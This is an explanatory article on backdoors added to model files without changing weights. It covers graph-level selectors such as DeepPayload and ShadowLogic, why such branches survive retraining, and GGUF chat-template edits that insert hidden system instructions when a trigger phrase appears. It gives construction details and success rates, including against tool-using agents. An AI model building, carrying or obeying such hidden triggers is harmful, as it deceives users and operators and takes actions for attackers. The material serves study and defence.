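# Tampering with model files and inference graphs: how added pre- and postprocessing steps work and how they are detected

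## What does a model file contain, and where can a step be added?

Users receive a trained machine-learning model as a file or a folder of files. Most of the bytes are weights, the numbers that training adjusted. To use the model, a program has to prepare the input, do the calculations with the weights, and turn the resulting numbers into a label, a sentence or a command. Many model files contain instructions for part of that work, and some contain instructions for all of it. Someone who edits those instructions can change what users get from the model without changing any of the weights.

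Serialisation converts a model in a program's memory into a form that can be stored on disk or sent over a network, and loading (or deserialisation) reverses this. A serialisation format sets the rules for both. According to *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025), a serialised model file may contain the architecture, the learned parameters, and the state of the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Many formats store the architecture as a computational graph. Each node represents one operation, such as a multiplication or a comparison, and each edge carries a tensor (an array of numbers) from the output of one node to the input of another.

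In the specification of ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks, each node in the graph lists the names of its inputs and outputs. An edge exists wherever one node's output name appears among another node's inputs. The graph may contain no cycles, and every node must come after the nodes it depends on. Within those rules, adding a step to the calculation can take as little as one new node and one changed name. The node's own name is optional and serves only for diagnosis, so it can't be relied on to show what the node does.

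### One photograph and one chat message

The whole chain from raw input to usable result is the pipeline:

y = post(f(pre(x)))

Here x is the raw input, f is the trained model, and y is the final output that the user or another program receives. Preprocessing, pre, covers every step that changes the input before it reaches the model. Postprocessing, post, covers every step that changes the model's output to produce y.

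*Using the SavedModel format*, a guide to one of the file formats of Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, uses a portrait of the computer scientist Grace Hopper as its example. The preprocessing code resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales its colour values to the range that MobileNet, a small image classifier, takes as input. MobileNet returns 1,000 scores, one for each category it can recognise. The postprocessing code sorts the scores, keeps the five highest and looks up their names in a text file. The top three names, in order, are "military uniform", "bow tie" and "suit". If someone swapped two lines of that text file, the program would print a different name for the same scores, and testing MobileNet alone would not reveal the change.

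A chat message needs more processing. Suppose a user types "Hi there!" to a language model. A chat template, a small program usually written in the Jinja2 language, first adds markers that show who is speaking. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* shows the formatted text for Google's Gemma 4: a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that closes the turn, and then the same arrangement for the model's reply. A tokeniser converts this text to tokens, which are integer codes for words and pieces of words. The middle of the formula is now a loop, in which f scores every token that could come next, the program picks one and appends it, and f runs again until an end marker appears. Postprocessing turns the tokens back into text and removes the markers. In many applications it also separates the visible reply from the model's reasoning and from its calls to outside tools. The user sees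 the typed message and the reply, but normally not the text that the model read.

The developer decides whether to include pre and post in the model file. In TensorFlow's example, the saved file contains only f, while the resizing and label lookup stay in a Python script. Microsoft's *Built-in model pre-processing with ONNX* moves image resizing from an Android app's code into the model. AMD's *ONNX End-to-End Flow* does the same with resizing and normalisation so that they can run on the company's neural processor, which reduces delay and power use. Extra operations at the front or back of a graph are therefore common and mostly legitimate, so an auditor who finds one has to establish who added it and what it does.

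### What the formats hold

All seven formats below store weights. They differ in what else they store.

| Format | Graph of operations | Templates and settings | Can the file make code run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch file with pickle | Usually none; separate Python code defines the calculation | Any Python object the author saved | Yes, at loading |
| Keras | A description of the layers | Layer settings | Yes, through Lambda layers in older HDF5 files |
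| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes | Vocabularies and other text files | No Python, but some operations can reach files and the network |
| TFLite | Yes | Optional metadata | No Python; the runtime supplies the operations |
| ONNX | Yes | Free metadata fields | Only operators that the runtime already implements |
| GGUF | None | Settings, tokeniser, chat template | The template is a small program that runs on every prompt |
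| safetensors | None | None; separate files hold them | No |

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects. It is the default for PyTorch weights, according to *Pickle Scanning*, a help page from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for models. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can include calls to arbitrary functions, so loading a hostile pickle can run an attacker's code. Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to fix this. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file consists of a header of at most 100 MB that describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers, and the format is now the default on the hub. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that the format allows only numerical tensor data. This restriction doesn't cover the tokeniser and template that a language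 model also needs, which are stored in text files alongside the safetensors file. The template is usually in "tokenizer_config.json" or "chat_template.jinja", according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026).

Keras, the high-level interface of TensorFlow, stores a model as layers with their settings. One kind of layer, the Lambda layer, wraps an arbitrary Python function, and Nabeel and Starov name it as a source of vulnerabilities in older Keras files. When a developer saves a model as a SavedModel, TensorFlow traces the operations that the Python code performs and stores the resulting graph instead of the code, together with the weights and any vocabulary files. Nabeel and Starov found that several of the operations that survive saving can still read files, write files or send data over a network, and they cite TensorFlow's own security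 documentation, which treats models as programs. A SavedModel can also offer several callable functions, so inspecting one leaves the others unexamined. TensorFlow calls the description of each function a signature, which is unrelated to a cryptographic signature. TFLite packs a graph and its weights into a compact file for phones and other small devices.

GGUF is a single-file format popular for running language models on ordinary computers. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, a file contains the weights, numerical settings such as the context length, the tokeniser's vocabulary and, optionally, a chat template. The specification mentions a computational graph only as a future extension. The program that loads the file reads the name of an architecture, such as "llama", and uses its own code to perform the calculation. An intruder therefore can't add a node to a graph in a GGUF file, but can edit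 the template, the vocabulary and the settings.

ONNX is a file format, and ONNX Runtime is one program that executes files in that format. The ONNX specification allows a program to interpret the graph, translate it into machine code or build it into hardware. ONNX Runtime first rewrites the graph for speed and then divides it among the available processors, so the graph that runs can differ from the graph on disk even without tampering. It also checks that a model conforms to the specification, but a model with an added branch that changes the answer for certain photographs can pass this check. The ONNX Runtime documentation warns that a conforming model can still be malicious, for example by wasting memory or computing power, and recommends inspecting files from untrusted sources and trying them in a safe environment.

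### Three places for an added step

An added step is an operation, template line or piece of code that the model's original publisher did not put in the pipeline. It can go into the graph, the text files and metadata that accompany the weights, or code that runs when a program loads the model.

A new operation can be added to the graph before the first layer, between two layers or after the last one, making it part of pre, f or post respectively. ONNX also allows nested subgraphs, which are whole graphs stored as an attribute of a single node and used for conditions and loops. A listing of only the top-level nodes would miss any operation added inside a subgraph.

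Text files and metadata include the chat template, the tokeniser's vocabulary, the list of labels and the settings for resizing an image. Some of these are configuration, but the chat template is a program. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, stress that Jinja2 supports conditions, loops and text manipulation, which legitimate templates need for tool calls and reasoning modes, and that the template runs at every call before the model receives anything. Someone who adds a condition to the template can change what the model reads without changing any number in the file.

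Loading code comes from pickle instructions, Lambda layers, or Python scripts that some model repositories ship with their weights. It runs with the permissions of the program that loads the model, so it can replace pre or post in memory while the stored weights and template remain unchanged since release.

### Changed results, malware and trained backdoors

Some added steps act on every input, and an ordinary test will usually show them. A backdoor is harder to catch because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, define a trigger as a specific input pattern or computational condition that brings on the malicious output. If g is the published pipeline, t(x) equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and a(x) is the result that the attacker wants, then the altered pipeline g′ behaves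 as follows:

g′(x) = g(x) if t(x) = 0

g′(x) = a(x) if t(x) = 1

Accuracy tests are weak evidence because of the upper line. If one in a million ordinary inputs contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 of them has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The upper line does not always hold exactly. Childress and colleagues note that some malicious subgraphs shift the output slightly even without the trigger, and an examiner can measure that shift.

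Malware in a model file attacks the computer rather than the model's answers, which may stay correct. It might steal passwords or open a connection for remote control. Fogel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, that let a chat template execute commands on the user's machine. Rendering templates in a restricted environment fixes that flaw but doesn't stop a template from adding a hidden sentence to the prompt, because templates are meant to add text. Düzgün explains that runtimes never read bytes appended to a GGUF file after the last tensor, so a program hidden there doesn't affect the answers and does nothing until something else extracts and starts it. The safetensors loader rejects files with such extra bytes. A single edited file can both attack the computer and change the answers, and loading code in particular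 can do either.

Most earlier research on backdoors dealt with behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights of f, either by planting doctored examples in the training data or by fine-tuning the finished model. A graph-level backdoor, also known as an architectural backdoor, consists of added or rewired operations. Childress and colleagues report an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who reset all the weights of a network and retrained it on clean images. The architectural backdoor still succeeded in 96.2 per cent of attempts, while a conventional weight backdoor succeeded in less than 2 per cent. This is one controlled study, but the result is unsurprising because retraining changes the weights and leaves the graph's operations and connections as they were.

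### Who can edit the file

Model files often reach users through third parties. The firms that train open language models typically release them at full numerical precision, and volunteers then quantise them, storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories and with 3,130 distinct chat templates. Users take high download counts as a sign of safety, but Hugging Face does not check whether a redistributed template matches the original.

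Anyone who quantises a model can edit its file, and so can anyone who uploads a copy under a new account. When someone converts a model to another format, the conversion software may tamper with it without their knowledge. Childress and colleagues describe a tampered export tool that added dormant subgraphs to clean architectures as it wrote them to ONNX or TensorFlow files. Later, an intruder may gain write access to a company's model registry (the internal store from which its servers fetch models) or to the device that runs the model. DeepPayload, an attack published in 2021, added operations to models already packaged in phone apps.

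These attackers need no training data and no role in training, and they do not have to alter any weights. A re-uploader does not need access to the user's server either, because the user downloads the file and installs it there. Fogel and colleagues contrast template backdoors with poisoning the training data, which requires access to training, and with rewriting a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model), which requires control of the deployment. A template backdoor requires only permission to publish on a platform from which people download models. A registry or device intruder, however, must first break in, but can then work with a finished model and no knowledge of how the publisher trained it.

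GGUF has metadata fields for a model's source, its parent model and the person who quantised it. These fields help trace an untampered file, but anyone who rewrites the template can rewrite them too. Stronger checks use hashes and signatures.

A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes. In practice, any change to the file, even to one character of a template, produces a different hash. A user who gets the publisher's hash through a channel the attacker does not control can therefore check whether a downloaded copy is identical to the publisher's file.

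A signature is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a particular key vouched for a particular hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Model-signing schemes differ mainly in how they connect keys to people or organisations. However, someone who quantises a model, alters its template and then signs the result still produces a valid signature.

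## How can added graph operations change an output only when a trigger appears?

Ordinary software can hide a backdoor in an if-statement that makes the program take a different path when a message contains a secret word. Neural networks rarely contain such branches. Most graphs multiply, add and compare numbers, and carry out the same operations on every input. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed that a few of these operations can together act as an if-statement, and that an attacker can add them to a finished model without retraining it.

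BadNets (2017), the best-known attack that poisons a model's training data, is of little use against a model already packaged in a phone app, because the weights are frozen and the attacker has no training data. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who has only the compiled model file and a way to replace it with an altered copy.

### A detector beside the model, a selector after it

Li and colleagues explain their design with a classifier that takes a photograph and returns two probabilities, one for "cat" and one for "dog". The attacker wants the answer "dog" whenever the picture contains a red alert icon. The original graph has one route from input to output, through the trained network. The altered graph adds a second route, in which a small separate network, the trigger detector, takes the same photograph and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of the icon. The two routes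 meet in a selector, which uses the score to choose between the trained network's answer and a fixed answer stored in the graph as a constant.

The attack leaves the trained network's weights and operations unchanged. It adds a resizing operation, the detector's layers, the constant and the selector. The resizing operation scales images to the 160 by 160 pixels the detector takes, whatever size the host model uses. The new output node has the same name as the old one, so the app that calls the model needs no change. Anyone who opens the graph can see a path from the input to the output that bypasses every layer of the original network, which is one of the patterns a graph audit looks for.

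The selector uses only arithmetic. Let s be the detector's score, b the trained network's answer and a the fixed answer:

x = s − 0.5

m = sign(ReLU(x))

y = m × a + (1 − m) × b

ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Sign then turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. So m can only be 0 or 1, and 1 − m is the other value. The graph repeats each value to match the length of an answer, which produces two masks. Multiplying an answer by a mask of ones leaves it unchanged, while multiplying it by a mask of zeros turns every number in it into 0. One mask always holds ones and the other zeros, so the sum equals exactly one of the two answers.

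Suppose the trained network returns (0.8, 0.2) for a photograph of a cat, meaning 80 per cent cat and 20 per cent dog. The attacker's fixed answer is (0.01, 0.99). The detector returns 0.2 for the plain photograph and 0.9 when the icon is in view. For simplicity, this example assumes that the icon does not affect the trained network's own answer.

| Step | Without the icon | With the icon |
|---|---|---|
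| Detector score s | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| x = s − 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| m | 0 | 1 |
| m × a | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.99) |
| (1 − m) × b | (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Final output y | (0.8, 0.2): cat | (0.01, 0.99): dog |

The subtraction in the first line corrects a mistake in the original. Li and colleagues describe a threshold of 0.5, but the selector they print chooses the fixed answer for any positive value, even a score of 0.2. A detector that returns probabilities hardly ever returns exactly zero, so the altered model would output "dog" for almost every input.

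The sign operation makes the graph choose one of the two answers instead of mixing them. If the graph used the raw score as the weight, a score of 0.2 would mix the answers into (0.642, 0.358). The label would still be "cat", but every ordinary answer would shift towards the attacker's, and anyone comparing probabilities with a clean copy would see the difference. Designers of trainable networks avoid such abrupt steps because training needs smooth slopes, but a model that has finished training no longer needs them.

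Unlike an if-statement, which runs only the branch it needs, the selector requires the graph to compute both answers for every input and then discard one. The detector therefore slows the model down even for ordinary users.

### What Li and colleagues measured

The detector added little running time. It has 30,625 weights, compared with 3.5 million in MobileNetV2, the smallest of the five image classifiers that Li and colleagues altered. The time to process one image rose from 28.7 to 29.6 milliseconds in MobileNetV2 and from 191.7 to 193.0 milliseconds in VGG16, the largest. The increase was under 2 milliseconds in all five.

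The researchers trained each detector using five photographs of the trigger object and a public image collection, into which they pasted the trigger at varying sizes and angles. They needed none of the victim's training data. They then asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, including indoor shots, outdoor shots and portraits, some without a trigger object and some with one of three.

| Trigger object | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy |
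|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 97.4% | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 98.0% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 85.7% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were correct. Recall is the share of photographs containing the trigger that set off the detector, and so the chance that showing the trigger changes the answer. It is 89.3 per cent for the alert icon and not much better than even for the handwritten letter. Li and colleagues give 93.5 per cent as the rate at which the backdoor can be triggered, but in their table this is the detector's overall accuracy for the alert icon, which also counts the plain photographs it correctly ignored.

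The percentages for the icon are consistent with a test of 170 photographs in which the detector found the icon in 75 of the 84 that contained it and falsely reported it in two of the 86 that did not. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a separate test also suggests that it is low. Li and colleagues ran 2,000 ordinary images through each of the five classifiers before and after the change, and accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. They attribute the loss to false alarms. A false alarm lowers accuracy only when the original answer was right, so the drops correspond to false alarms on roughly 1.3 to 2 per cent of ordinary images.

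That rate is high for something meant to stay hidden. The 97.4 per cent precision holds only when about half the photographs contain the icon, as they did in the test. In daily use almost none would, so nearly every activation would be a mistake. Running a few hundred ordinary photographs through the altered model and a trusted copy would probably reveal several disagreements, with the altered model giving the same wrong label each time. Testing accuracy without a trusted copy is a much weaker check, because accuracy already varies by up to 12 points among the five classifiers.

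Li and colleagues also tried the method on Android apps. Among 43,507 apps, they found 116 that contained a TensorFlow or TFLite model, and used an automated process to unpack each app, alter its model and rebuild it. Of the rebuilt apps, 54 ran normally. Twenty-one of those had more than 100,000 downloads, including payment apps and a parental-control app. In demonstrations, a traffic-sign app identified a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping", and a banknote reader for blind people identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, flagged none of the altered apps, whose program code was unchanged.

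Of the 62 apps that resisted, 34 had protection against repackaging, such as a start-up check that the developer's signature is still valid. The attack failed on the other 28 because of limits in the prototype. For example, it could not decode some file variants or handle models that do not take colour images. More engineering would probably overcome most of these limits. The 54 in 116 figure therefore measures how many developers left the model file open to replacement. An attacker would still have to get the rebuilt app or altered file onto someone's phone, and Li and colleagues did not report finding any apps that had been tampered with.

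These results date from 2021 and cover the apps and image classifiers of that time. Researchers have since built detectors with no false alarms and applied the idea to language models and other systems. They have also asked what happens to the added branch when the user trains the model further, which Li and colleagues did not address.

### Why retraining may leave the branch in place

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues named this family of attacks in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They found only two earlier works close to theirs, one of them DeepPayload. Their attack targets a developer who copies a model's definition from open-source code, discards any weights that come with it and trains the network from scratch on new data.

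In one such attack, the trigger is a checkerboard of three by three pixels in the corner of an image. An added branch bypasses the early layers and uses the original image to compute a number that becomes large only where very light and very dark pixels lie close together. The network adds this number to its internal values shortly before the final layers. The number is close to zero unless the checkerboard is present, in which case it outweighs the results of the earlier layers. The attacker cannot choose in advance which wrong answer the network gives, because that depends on weights that have not been trained yet.

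To test whether the branch survives such retraining, Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared networks containing their own architectural backdoor, BadNets, or a backdoor made by editing trained weights by hand. They reset all the weights and trained each network on photographs of 12 celebrities, repeating the training 50 times. The two weight backdoors disappeared completely. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to random guessing when the checkerboard was present, and in their example, the network labels every marked face as Will Smith. It also modestly reduced accuracy on unmarked faces.

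They also ran a milder test, in which they took networks trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the BadNets one faded over several passes, but the architectural one remained.

A little calculus explains the result. Training adjusts each weight w according to how much a small change in w would change the model's output. In the selector described above, m depends only on the raw image and not on the trained network's weights, so

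∂y/∂w = (1 − m) × ∂b/∂w

When the trigger is absent, m is 0 and the right-hand side is ∂b/∂w, so the network trains as if nothing had been added. When the trigger is present, m is 1 and the right-hand side is 0. Even if the developer's data happened to include the trigger with the correct label, the training procedure would detect the error in the fixed answer but could not correct it, because a zero gradient leaves the network's weights unchanged.

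Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, make the same argument for a branch that multiplies the network's output by zero when the trigger appears. To test it, they trained pairs of networks, one clean and one with an added branch, from the same random starting point. The trained weights were identical bit for bit, so inspecting the weights alone would not reveal the branch.

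The branch must also survive training. Langford and colleagues built their detectors from fixed operations that imitate a computer chip's logic gates. These operations contain no weights, so training cannot change them. The DeepPayload detector, however, is a small trained network. The sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so no gradient passes back through it to the detector, and ordinary fine-tuning should leave the detector's weights mostly unchanged. Resetting every weight in the graph would make the detector's output meaningless. Li and colleagues tested neither case because they targeted models that developers had already released.

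Logic gates also allow triggers other than checkerboards, because they can implement any condition on the input that a person can state exactly. Langford and colleagues used this to let the attacker choose any trigger and, in half of their designs, the wrong answer too. They sorted the designs into 12 types by how the branch recognises the trigger, whether its signal travels through the main network or separately, and whether the attacker wants a particular answer or any wrong one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, every type worked on every triggered image and none lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Eleven types made the network between 3.5 and 8 per cent slower, while the other slowed it more than a hundredfold.

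These figures also cast some doubt on the 96.2 per cent quoted earlier, which Childress and colleagues attribute to tests on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The 2024 preprint reports a rate of 100 per cent on CIFAR-10. Both sources support the same general finding, but the 96.2 per cent figure is not reliable evidence until someone traces its source.

Retraining sometimes removes the backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that if a branch misfires during training, the trainable layers around it can come to compute the same quantity and subtract it, which cancels the backdoor. They also used an automated search to design backdoored architectures, and in nearly every case fine-tuning cancelled the effect within a few passes through the data. Retraining also changes what the network's internal values mean, which is a problem for a branch that reads those values instead of the raw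 image. Langford and colleagues based a defence on this, placing small trainable layers before and after the model so that the trigger reached the branch in distorted form. This removed most of the damage with little loss of accuracy.

A much simpler way the branch can be lost is if a developer rebuilds the architecture from a trusted source and copies over only the weights, since the branch was never in the weights. Fine-tuning preserves an added branch only when the developer keeps using the altered graph or definition.

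### ShadowLogic and the persistence test

In October 2024 HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI models, published demonstrations of the same idea under the name ShadowLogic, mainly using ONNX files. Its researchers describe the method as new, but DeepPayload already had its main elements, a trigger detector inside the graph and an override at the output. ShadowLogic added a wider range of triggers.

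The researchers first targeted ResNet, a common image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They added a branch that looked for pure red pixels. For each of the 11 photographs they list, the altered model gave its usual answer when the photograph was unmodified and "tench", a kind of fish, when a red square was added in the corner. The branch receives the image only after preprocessing has resized it and rescaled its colours, so the researchers first had to work out the pixel values that pure red would have after preprocessing. If a user's program prepared images differently, the branch might never activate.

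Another version had no visible trigger. Whenever ResNet classified an image as "German shepherd", the added operations changed the label to "Pomeranian". This is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because the condition occurs in ordinary use, and any accuracy test with enough pictures of German shepherds would expose it.

The researchers then altered YOLO, a model that finds and labels several objects in a video frame at once. When the frame contained both a person and a cup, the model stopped reporting the person. Anyone can therefore trigger the change by carrying a cup in front of the camera, without editing an image. This design uses a conditional operation from the file format instead of masks, so it leaves different traces in the graph than the earlier design. HiddenLayer reported no loss of performance for the altered YOLO model but gave no measurements. The examples show that the method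 can work, but they include no error rates.

HiddenLayer also asserted in 2024 that such changes persist through fine-tuning, but it did not describe a test. SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors* repeated the claim. Childress and colleagues wrote that ShadowLogic had survived a full retraining on ImageNet, an experiment that does not appear in HiddenLayer's account.

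In August 2025, the company published a test in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). Ring and Divyanshu trained a small classifier, of the kind a security camera might use, to tell whether an image contains a person. They wanted it to answer "no person" whenever a red square appeared in the top left corner. In one copy, they added a branch that checks for the square with fixed comparisons. ChatGPT wrote the code for this branch at their request, which suggests that the attack takes little skill. In another copy, they trained the backdoor into the weights, using images with a red square and false labels. They then fine-tuned both copies on clean data, as a customer might.

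| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attacker's answer on images with the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Added branch | 76.77% | 100% |
| Added branch, after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Backdoor in the weights, after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original, untampered model in the first row already gave the attacker's answer for 36.16 per cent of the marked images, presumably through ordinary mistakes. Ring and Divyanshu write that fine-tuning more than halved the effect of the weight backdoor, but the last row shows that it removed the effect entirely when measured against the original model.

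The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight backdoors, because the one tested lowered ordinary accuracy by more than nine points and worked only three times in four. The BadNets model in the earlier academic tests lost almost no accuracy and brought performance on triggered images down to chance. A better-made weight backdoor might have taken longer to fade. Ring and Divyanshu also used a single small network and gave no count of test images or repeated runs. Their employer has a commercial stake in the threat, and they closed by recommending its scanner. Still, the most important row shows 100 per cent before and after, which is the result expected from the calculus for a branch without weights and agrees with the two university studies. There is good evidence that such a backdoor persists as long as the altered definition stays in use.

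The branch also survived conversion, first to ONNX and then to TensorRT, the format that Nvidia uses to speed up models on its chips. A converter has to reproduce every operation that affects the output and cannot distinguish the ones an attacker added, so converting a suspect model to another format does not remove them.

### Beyond choosing between two answers

In *DeepPayload* and most of the ShadowLogic examples, the attacker chooses the false answer beforehand. Later work removes this limitation. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) changes the graphs of language models so that a trigger phrase weakens the model's safeguards against harmful requests.

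Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, do something related with models that handle images and text together. Their added step has the form

h′ = h + T(x) × v

Here h is the set of numbers passing between two layers in the middle of the network, v is a fixed list of numbers stored with the model, and T(x) is 1 if a chosen word or character occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. When T(x) is 0, the step adds nothing and the model runs as published. When the trigger appears, the step shifts h in the direction of v, which represents an idea such as a brand or violent content, and the remaining layers process the shifted values. The output is then a fluent answer or a complete picture that is biased toward that idea, and it differs from one input to the next. A tester looking for a recurring suspicious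 label, which would reveal DeepPayload, would therefore not find one. Briglia and colleagues report that the method worked for answering questions about images, generating pictures and ranking search results, across several families of models.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler et al., 2025) uses added operations to pass information between users whose requests a server processes together. Another attack, ImpNet, inserts the detector while a compiler is translating the graph for a particular machine, so the publisher's released file stays clean.

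## How can a chat template change what a language model reads?

An attacker can tamper with a GGUF file by editing its chat template, even though the file has no graph to add operations to. Fogel (2025) reported this method for the security company Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*.

### What the template does at every call

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The operator's standing instructions have the role "system", the person's messages "user", and the model's replies "assistant". For each reply, the template turns the whole list into a single string for the tokeniser. This happens before the model runs, so it is part of preprocessing.

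The chat window displays the list of messages, not the finished string. When a template adds a sentence to the string, the list does not change, so the window looks the same. Someone would have to print the string to see the added sentence.

Fogel and colleagues describe an altered template T′ in terms of the original template T:

T′(m) = T(m) if the latest user message does not contain τ

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the latest user message contains τ

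Here m is the list of messages, τ is the trigger phrase in capitals or lower case, and π is the attacker's text, formatted as a system message. The plus sign means that π comes before any instructions from the operator. Developers train chat models to prioritize system text over user text, so an instruction in π carries more weight than it would in the user's message.

As a harmless example, suppose a gardening assistant's template has been altered to insert "Mention tulips." when it finds the trigger "in spring". A user asks, "What should I plant in spring?"

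| Order in the string | Published template | Altered template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator's system text: "You help gardeners." | Inserted system text: "Mention tulips." |
| 2 | The user's question | Operator's system text: "You help gardeners." |
| 3 | Marker that opens the reply | The user's question |
| 4 | | Marker that opens the reply |

The user sees the question and a reply about tulips. If the user then asks "How deep should the bulbs go?", the altered template produces the same string as the published one, because the latest message doesn't contain the trigger. That string includes the earlier reply about tulips but not the instruction that prompted it, so printing it at this point won't reveal the tampering.

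The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can run to hundreds. The attacker wants a trigger phrase that the intended victims will type on their own but that rarely appears elsewhere. Fogel and colleagues used "please answer precisely" for factual questions and "include references if relevant" for research help. One template can hold several triggers, each with its own inserted text.

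### How reliably models follow the inserted text

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using either the clean or the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". Testing the clean template with the phrase shows whether the phrase affects accuracy by itself. When the phrase was present, the altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

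Mean accuracy fell from 0.896 with the clean template and no trigger to 0.148 with the altered template and the trigger. Results varied widely across models.

| Model | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.718 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.960 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.972 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.904 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.900 | 0.676 |
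| Mistral, 7B | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| Mistral, 8B | 0.884 | 0.292 |

Among the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma models, accuracy under the trigger fell as model size increased, but the two Mistral models went against this pattern. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions more faithfully also do so when the instructions are malicious, but note that their study does not establish the cause.

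The other two conditions changed accuracy by an average of 0.017, according to the study's summary, though the figures for the individual models average 0.021. Without the trigger, the altered template should make no difference at all, because the two strings are identical by definition and the researchers report using settings under which a model always gives the same output for the same input. Yet their tests on individual engines show differences of up to six answers in 500. These differences are far too small to affect the main result, but they mean that something other than the trigger varied, perhaps the software or the formatting of the two templates. An auditor could detect a formatting difference even without the trigger.

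The scoring checked only whether the correct answer appeared, so it would also have counted a refusal or a garbled reply as an error. The evidence that the errors were plausible comes from examples. When asked what year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1884 with the clean template and 1881 with the altered one.

In another test, the inserted text told the model to include the attacker's web address in its reply. No model did so without the trigger. With it, the average success rate was 90 per cent for a visible address, 81 per cent for one hidden in a comment that a web page would not display, and 67 per cent for an encoded one. The last two figures may come from smaller samples than reported. Fogel and colleagues report 100 questions per model for the encoded address, but all 18 rates are multiples of 20 per cent, as they would be with five questions. They report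 200 questions for the hidden address, but those rates are all multiples of 5 per cent. If the samples were that small, the published confidence intervals are too narrow.

The researchers also ran three of the models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the programs that load and run a model file. Accuracy with the trigger was between 0.020 and 0.098 in every combination, compared with at least 0.850 for the clean template without the trigger. This is expected because every engine runs the template before the model begins. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the choice of engine offers no protection.

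Ollama does not always run the template in a model file, according to the documentation of *ggufdoctor*, an open-source checker for GGUF templates. When Ollama imports a model, it compares the file's template with 37 known ones, and if the text is close enough to one of them, it uses a template of its own instead. But Ollama recognised only one of the ten real templates in the checker's test set, so few users can count on this substitution.

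### When the model can act

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to send messages or make payments. A hidden instruction can make it take an action as well as give a wrong answer. Fogel and colleagues report 3,868 episodes on two standard tests, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, where an attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
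|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, the rate on AgentDojo never exceeded 0.8 per cent. The rates in the middle column are higher because agents sometimes choose the attacker's tool on their own when its description sounds useful.

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. In about 46 per cent of its failed episodes on AgentDojo, that reasoning covered only the user's task and passed over the inserted instruction. In another 28 per cent the model ran out of tokens before acting, and in 15 per cent it got the attacker's account number wrong. Because the model rarely refused outright, Fogel and colleagues attribute the attack's low success rate to an accident of how the model works, not a safety property. That explanation fits the episodes with the token limit and the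 wrong number, but a model that repeatedly passes over the instruction is somewhat resistant to the attack, even if by accident. The comparison with the other two models is also uneven, because they received ready-made details for the tool call and Qwen3-8B did not. The researchers expect that supplying these details would close much of the gap, but they did not test this.

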